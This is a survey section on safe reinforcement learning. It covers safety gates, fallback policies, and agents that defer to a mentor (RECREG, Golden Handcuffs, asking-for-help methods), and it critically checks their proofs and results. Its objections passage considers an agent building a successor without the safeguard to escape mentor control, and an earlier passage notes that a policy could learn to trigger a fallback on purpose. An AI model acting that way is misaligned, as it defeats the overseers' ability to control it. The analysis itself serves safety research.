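In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) sample a finite set of still-plausible models and require the policy to be safe under all of them. They direct exploration through a constraint on epistemic uncertainty, so the learner needs no exploration bonus.

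### Which action goes into the memory

Many reinforcement learning algorithms store each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and learn from these records repeatedly. When the gate replaces an action, the engineer has to decide whether to store the original action or its replacement.

Suppose a plug-inserting robot mistakenly assigns a value of 8 to a hard push. A gentle push is worth 5, and the fallback, which backs away, leads to a value of 3. The gate rejects the hard push.

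| Stored action | Value of the hard push | What the task policy proposes next |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed one, with the fallback's result | Falls towards 3 | Gentle push |
| The executed one | Stays at 8 | Hard push again |
| The executed one, plus a value of zero for the rejected one | Falls towards 0 | Gentle push |

Storing the proposed action makes the gate part of the environment, so the policy learns what happens when it proposes a hard push while the gate is active. If the gentle push were worth only 2, the hard push would become the best proposal, and the policy would learn to trigger the fallback on purpose. The records also become misleading if engineers change the threshold or remove the gate. A world model trained on them would predict that pushing hard moves the arm backwards.

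Storing the executed action keeps the records accurate but leaves out the rejected action, so the policy may keep proposing it and the gate must block it each time. Neural Simplex controllers that learned only from replacement actions had this weakness.

According to *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), Recovery RL stores the proposed action. Shithil and Liu's SEVI stores the executed action and leaves the task reward and the learning rule unchanged. The value of a rejected action in SEVI can therefore change only through what the network learns from similar actions. SEVI's success rates still rose with the gate, so storing executed actions did no obvious harm on those tasks, but the experiments don't compare it with storing proposed actions.

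Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Recovery RL's choice doesn't stop a policy from repeatedly proposing unsafe actions that earn high rewards. The example suggests this is true only when the fallback earns more than the safe alternatives. Their criticism fits SEVI's choice better.

The paper's own method, RECREG, uses the third option. At a learning rate of 0.1, five rejections lower the value of the hard push from 8 to 4.7, below that of the gentle push. This works only if rewards are never negative, as the proof assumes. One of the test tasks gives rewards of 0 and −1, so zero would be the best possible value there unless one first shifted the rewards upwards.

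### RECREG: training both policies together

SafeMDP needs a safe seed and SOOPER a safe fallback. RECREG, by the two researchers behind the Gaussian-process shield, trains the fallback alongside the task policy. The fallback $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ learns only to minimise the probability of ever violating the constraint. An action $a$ passes at step $t$ if the state lies in a probabilistic safe set, meaning that

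$$\Pr\big(\text{violation} \mid a \text{ now, then } \pi_{\text{safe}}\big) < \epsilon_t .$$

As the fallback improves, more actions pass the gate. The constraint can refer to past events. In one grid world, an agent that enters a square marked B has to reach a square marked M within ten steps and stay there for two. The method adds the agent's progress on this rule to the state, which increases the number of states from 225 to 4,950.

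The safety theorem bounds the probability of a violation by $\epsilon$ if the fallback's risk from every starting state is below $\epsilon$, the step limits $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$, and the gate checks each action correctly. The proof omits the risk from the fallback's actions before the gate first approves a task-policy action. For example, let $\epsilon$ be 10% and each of two step limits 5%, and suppose every first action, including the fallback's, has a 9% risk. The gate rejects the task policy's action, and the fallback acts instead, with a 9% risk. At the second step, the fallback would have no risk, but the gate approves a task-policy action with a 4.9% risk. The probability of a violation over both steps is 13.5%. The valid bound is the fallback's initial risk plus the sum of the step limits, which can approach $2\epsilon$. Limiting each of these two terms to $\epsilon/2$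 restores the guarantee.

When the dynamics are unknown, a correct check takes a great deal of data. For the version that estimates a model by counting, every action in every state needs on the order of

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 |S| \ln\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

visits, where $H$ is how many steps ahead the gate looks and $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error. With the settings for a grid of 400 squares ($H=4$, $\epsilon'=0.0005$, $\delta=0.0001$ and five actions), this comes to about 430 billion visits per action and square, before any constant factor. These include the squares next to the lava. The convergence proof similarly requires the learner to try every action infinitely often, although the gate exists to prevent some of them.

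### While the fallback is still poor

Early in training, RECREG can fail in two ways. The gate may not yet flag a dangerous action, so the action passes and the task policy may learn to choose it. Or the gate may flag the action but pass control to a fallback that hasn't yet learned to avoid the danger. The convergence proof starts the fallback's cost estimates at zero, so the fallback rates all actions as equally safe until the first violation. Only the version with an exact dynamics model meets the constraint from the first episode.

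RECREG normally reuses each observed step to learn about every possible stage of the safety rule. In an ablation without this reuse, the fallback learned more slowly and the agent achieved a low safety probability.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the two versions that learn the dynamics or the risk on nine small tasks. The table shows the average reward and the share of safe episodes over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs, so it leaves out violations from earlier in training. The last column shows the results for ordinary learning with a fixed penalty for violations.

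| Task | Required | RECREG, model-free | RECREG, model-based | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.7, 96.1% | −22.9, 98.5% | −22.3, 97.5% |
| Bridge crossing, second version | 99% | 0.67, 99.5% | 0.68, 98.5% | 0.41, 98.5% |
| Colour bomb, rule 2 | 95% | 0.94, 99.6% | 0.89, 99.3% | 1.00, 99.6% |
| Colour bomb, second version, rule 3 | 99% | 26.5, 97.9% | 23.2, 99.6% | 22.4, 94.7% |
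| Mini Pacman | 99% | 0.91, 89.4% | 0.06, 98.4% | 0.93, 88.3% |

In Goodall and Belardinelli's tables, each version missed the safety target on four of the nine tasks, although they say both versions reach it in almost all cases. Several misses are small. The description of the second colour-bomb task gives a target of 97.5% instead of 99%. With that target, the model-free version missed it on one task and the model-based version on three. The tables leave out Recovery RL, which Goodall and Belardinelli call the closest competitor.

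In Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states, RECREG performed worse when it did not know the exact dynamics. With them, it earned a reward of 0.995 and was safe in 99.7% of episodes. The model-free version earned nearly as much, but the ghost caught it in about a tenth of episodes. The model-based version was much safer than the model-free one, but it picked up the food in only 6% of episodes.

A version with a latent world model played Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. Under one safety rule, it scored 3,140, compared with 2,440 for the same learner without a gate, and its violation rate was 16% lower. Under a second rule, which required surfacing within 30 steps of picking up a diver, the gate cut the violation rate by 86%. An earlier shield had slightly fewer violations under both rules but scored lower. The gate allowed a 1% risk at every step, and a game can last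 27,000 steps, so the limits add up to far more than 100% and the safety theorem gives no guarantee here.

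## Deferring to a mentor in an unknown environment

Every gate described so far needs someone to define a violation, through a force limit, labelled failures or a cost signal. In an open-ended environment, an agent can cause harm that nobody thought to list, and some of it is irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two untried actions. One leads to "Heaven", where rewards stay high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they stay low. The agent cannot tell from its past observations which action is which, so no algorithm can guarantee the right choice.

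Safe exploration methods avoid this problem with a seed or fallback that engineers already know is safe. Another solution is a mentor, a trusted person or policy that chooses the action whenever the agent asks. The mentor serves as the fallback policy, and the gate determines when the agent asks.

### A pessimist that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealised agent that starts with a countable set of world models and a prior weight for each. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every step. It then collects the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models.

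Suppose three models have weights of 90%, 7% and 3%, and predict values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for a new action. All three predict 0.6 for a familiar action. With $\beta = 95\%$, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the new action, because both predict at least 0.8. With $\beta = 98\%$, it must also consider the third model, which predicts 0, so it stays with the familiar action.

An agent this pessimistic would hardly explore, so it learns better strategies from the mentor. At each step, it samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their current weights, and computes what the mentor would earn in that world. It asks for help if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

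Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers any event $E$ that a program could recognise within set limits on time and memory. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $\mu_E$ a copy in which all rewards are zero once $E$ has happened. Until then, the two make identical predictions, so no observation can count against $\mu_E$ without counting equally against $\mu$. As long as $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent considers, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of the copy, then

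$$\Pr(\text{the agent itself is ever the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even think of it, but the agent must be extremely pessimistic. If $w(\mu_E)$ is $2^{-120}$, a 1% bound requires $1-\beta$ to be below $10^{-38}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take the first actions, so that the agent starts with much more weight on the true environment.

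The agent does more than imitate the mentor, however large $\beta$ is. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. The theorems on performance and asking give no rates, so they don't bound how many steps the agent needs to catch up with the mentor.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

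*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) obtains similar caution from a simpler mechanism and proves rates for it. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore believes that it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new.

The agent normally follows the policy with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. Value is the discounted sum of future rewards multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so a constant reward of 1 has value 1 and a constant reward of $-L$ has value $-L$. A mentor acts instead whenever the predicted value is $-1$ or lower.

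Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to a lasting disaster, in which every reward from now on is $-L$. In all other cases the value is at most 1, so

$$V \le (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,p .$$

The right-hand side is $-1$ or lower if

$$p \ge \frac{2}{L+1} .$$

With $L = 999$, assigning a 0.2% probability to a reward of $-L$ is enough to make the agent call the mentor. Low rewards alone can't trigger this call, because rewards between 0 and 1 never bring the value below 0. The true environment never gives $-L$, so any probability the agent assigns to it reflects epistemic uncertainty.

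Discounting weakens the trigger for disasters that are brief or far away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and all other rewards equal to 1, the agent must assign a probability of 20% to a disaster that lasts only for the next step before the mentor takes over. If a disaster is certain to begin in 619 steps, the predicted value is still just above $-1$, so the mentor would not yet take over.

### Novelty as a short description

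The agent has reason to expect disaster in unfamiliar situations because its universal prior includes every environment that a computer program can simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

A moment's stopping complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reads the agent's history step by step and halts at exactly that moment. A low stopping complexity means that the moment is novel. For example, the moment a reactor first exceeds 400 degrees can be picked out by a short program, "Stop when the reactor first exceeds 400 degrees". An uneventful moment has nothing to single it out, so the shortest program may have to contain the number of the step.

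For each of these programs, the prior contains an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the program halts and then gives $-L$ forever. The agent can't have ruled this environment out, because its predictions so far match those of the true one. A shorter program gives the environment more weight, so the agent's probability of disaster rises at novel moments. Once that probability reaches $2/(L+1)$, the mentor takes over.

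The safety guarantee follows from this. Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that decides whether event $E$ has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C} ,$$

the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. The constant $C$ depends on the programming language but not on the event. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is.

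The required $L$ doubles with every extra bit of $K(E)+C$. With $L = 999$, the guarantee covers only events with $K(E)+C$ below 10 bits, which excludes almost anything an engineer would worry about. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an $L$ of at least $10^{30}$, even if $C$ is zero.

Novelty also wears off. The agent's own policy can cause the $n$-th occurrence of $E$ only if

$$n\,\log_2^2(n+1) > L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C} .$$

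At the smallest sufficient $L$, the guarantee ends as soon as a mentor has caused $E$ once. If $L$ is 1,024 times larger, the first 37 occurrences must all come from mentors. So if a mentor makes the same harmful mistake often enough, the guarantee no longer protects against the agent repeating it.

### How often the mentor has to act

The number of safety deferrals is limited because the agent learns from every disaster that fails to happen. If it gives probability $\alpha$ to a negative reward at the next step, and the true environment never gives one, the logarithm of the true environment's weight rises by at least $\alpha$ on average. That weight starts at $w$ and can't exceed 1, so these probabilities add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$ over the agent's lifetime. For rewards $s$ steps ahead, the limit is $s\ln(1/w)$. A predicted value of $-1$ requires a discounted probability of negative rewards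 of at least $1/L$. Combining these limits over all future steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of safety deferrals}] \le \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w .$$

For $L = 999$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, the bound is about 6.9 million steps, or 80 days at one step per second. A 100-bit event needs an $L$ of $10^{30}$, which raises the bound to about $7 \times 10^{33}$ steps. The actual number may be much lower, but a guarantee against more complicated events comes with a weaker limit on the mentor's workload.

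Mentors also take over at random times, so that the agent can learn strategies it would not try itself. Each takeover starts at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t/\big(6(1-\gamma)\big)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, mentors choose about 70% of the actions around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

The capability theorem says what the agent gains from this. Let $V_t^\tau$ be the true value of following mentor $\tau$ from step $t$ on, and $V_t$ the agent's own. For mentors whose chance of being picked stays above a fixed level,

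$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\Big(0,\ \max_\tau V_t^\tau - V_t\Big)^2\right] = O\big(T^{2/3}\ln T\big) .$$

The average shortfall therefore goes to zero, and the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. But a squared shortfall can't exceed 1, so the sum is at most $T$ even without the theorem. With the theorem's constants, a single mentor and the same $L$, $\gamma$ and $w$, the bound falls below $T$ only after about $2 \times 10^{25}$ steps, which would take 700 million years at a billion steps per second.

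The comparison also starts from wherever the agent is. If the agent were already in "Hell", the mentor could do no better from there, and the shortfall would be zero. The capability theorem therefore does not protect against traps, so that protection has to come from the safety guarantee.

### Objections to the agent

Nobody can build the agent as defined, because no computer can calculate the universal prior. Cohen and Hutter's restriction to events that a program can recognise quickly would make it computable, but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which also favour simple explanations, could approximate it. They have not tested this, and a network that assigns too little probability to disaster would fail to trigger the fallback, as an overconfident safety critic does.

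The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. The first cure for a disease may be as easy to describe as the first poisoning, and a sufficiently large $L$ prevents the agent from achieving the cure if no mentor can. More capable mentors would help, but they must also be safe. A mentor who would never cause a catastrophe alone may have to take over in a situation that the agent's policy created, such as an aircraft already in a steep dive.

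The agent might also build a successor without the safeguard. A mentor could then take over the original agent and still be unable to stop the successor. If a short program could recognise the construction of a successor from the agent's history, the safety guarantee would cover that event too. The guarantee may not help if the agent builds the successor through a long series of ordinary-looking steps.

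### Asking when the nearest example is too far away

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids the universal prior by measuring how similar situations are. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x$, described by $n$ numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids a catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes this probability and learns only from the mentor's answers. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these probabilities over all steps.

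The central assumption is local generalisation. If $\pi_m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then for any two inputs

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi_m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi_m(x'))\big| \le G\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The action the mentor would take for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should thus be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the inputs need a description that places these two spots far apart.

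This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, and the inputs are divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. With $G = 1$ and inputs between 0 and 1, a wrong guess can carry an average risk of 0.0025%. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has about a 0.001% chance of having avoided catastrophe, although the mentor would have avoided it with certainty. In general, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100% if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero.

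The agent therefore also needs to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. It runs a standard learning algorithm on this class to propose an action at each step. It then finds the nearest input for which the mentor recommended the same action. If that input is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor. The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance test limits the loss from each mistake to $G\varepsilon$.

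With the thresholds in the 2024 paper, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, while the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. In the 2025 paper, by the same three authors and Liévano-Karim, $\varepsilon$ is $T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The agent then makes about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes, and multiplying that number by $\varepsilon$ gives a total loss of about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The number of questions falls to about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

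Plaut and colleagues also extend the guarantee to rewards in environments with traps. One wrong action may put the agent on a worse path for all the remaining steps, which multiplies the possible loss by about $T$. The total loss is then about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the average loss per step still goes to zero. This guarantee compares the agent with a mentor that starts from the same initial state and follows its own path, so an agent that entered "Hell" while the mentor went to "Heaven" would fail. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such result for infinitely many states, since earlier results let the agent eventually ask about every state.

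The rates depend heavily on the number of dimensions. The table leaves out all constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions $n$ | Share of steps with a question, $T$ = 1 million | $T$ at which the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

A robot with cameras would therefore ask its mentor at almost every step unless it could compress its images to very few numbers. Existing data could reduce how often the agent asks, because it would not have to cover the whole space with questions. The proof also assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs.

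### Trained agents often ask too late

Real detectors fall well short of this. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested them in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. An expert agent, trained on the test version, took over whenever the first agent asked for help.

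The researchers compared methods over 1,000 game levels, with the agent asking for help equally often under each. Asking based on any of five measures of uncertainty about the next action worked better than having no help, with no significant difference between the five. But the agent mostly asked when it reached the wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better than all five. A separate anomaly detector that used the agent's internal representation of the image only matched random asking.

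The researchers showed that much better timing was possible by training two further policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both beat every other method. The one that received the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Because running right was enough to earn the reward in training, the agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, a limitation it shares with the world model that ignores hairline cracks.

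CoinRun is a single game, but a broader comparison found similar problems. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms, using more than 2,600 trained policies. The agent had no access to the expert or the test tasks during training, and it incurred a penalty for each step under the expert's control. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several.

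Danesh and colleagues chose a threshold without the expert by simulating the test. They weakened a copy of the agent by training it on fewer tasks, and used the original agent as the expert. Thresholds chosen this way were usually almost as good as thresholds chosen on the real test. In 10 of the 19 environments, however, a policy trained directly on the test tasks with the real expert did substantially better. The main weakness was therefore the rule itself rather than the choice of threshold, since a single uncertainty score was not enough to determine when help was worthwhile.

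### When the mentor can fail too

More recent experiments give stronger support for using uncertainty as a signal. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers applied the variance formula of a Gaussian process to the policy's internal representations, which requires no second policy or retraining. The variance was about as useful as disagreement between two policies for deciding which cases to hand to a stronger policy, and it was up to about 50 times faster to compute.

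On the standard tasks, a score could do well by recognising which tasks had few demonstrations, so the researchers also altered the camera images, instructions and robot states within each task. A variance score computed from the part of the network that generates the movements was then better than disagreement at choosing which cases to hand over to a stronger policy trained on the same kinds of alterations. The researchers judged each score by how much the stronger policy improved on the original one. This improvement could be negative, because the stronger policy also makes mistakes. A mentor that can fail in this way would not satisfy the safety assumption behind the Golden Handcuffs guarantee.

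If mentors can fail, the agent should also consider whether asking will help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a tunnel-exploring robot on 134 simulated missions in which people could guide it by placing waypoints. The robot learned to predict how much new area it would explore alone and after help. Its learned policy made more progress per request than a fixed rule that asked when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or found no new area for 10, and it reduced the operators' workload.

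The training reward counts only explored area, so a robot that expected to make good progress would have no reason to ask the mentor for help, even at the edge of a shaft. A safety gate would need to predict how much the mentor would reduce the risk of a violation. If the mentor is unlikely to help, the robot needs another fallback, such as stopping.
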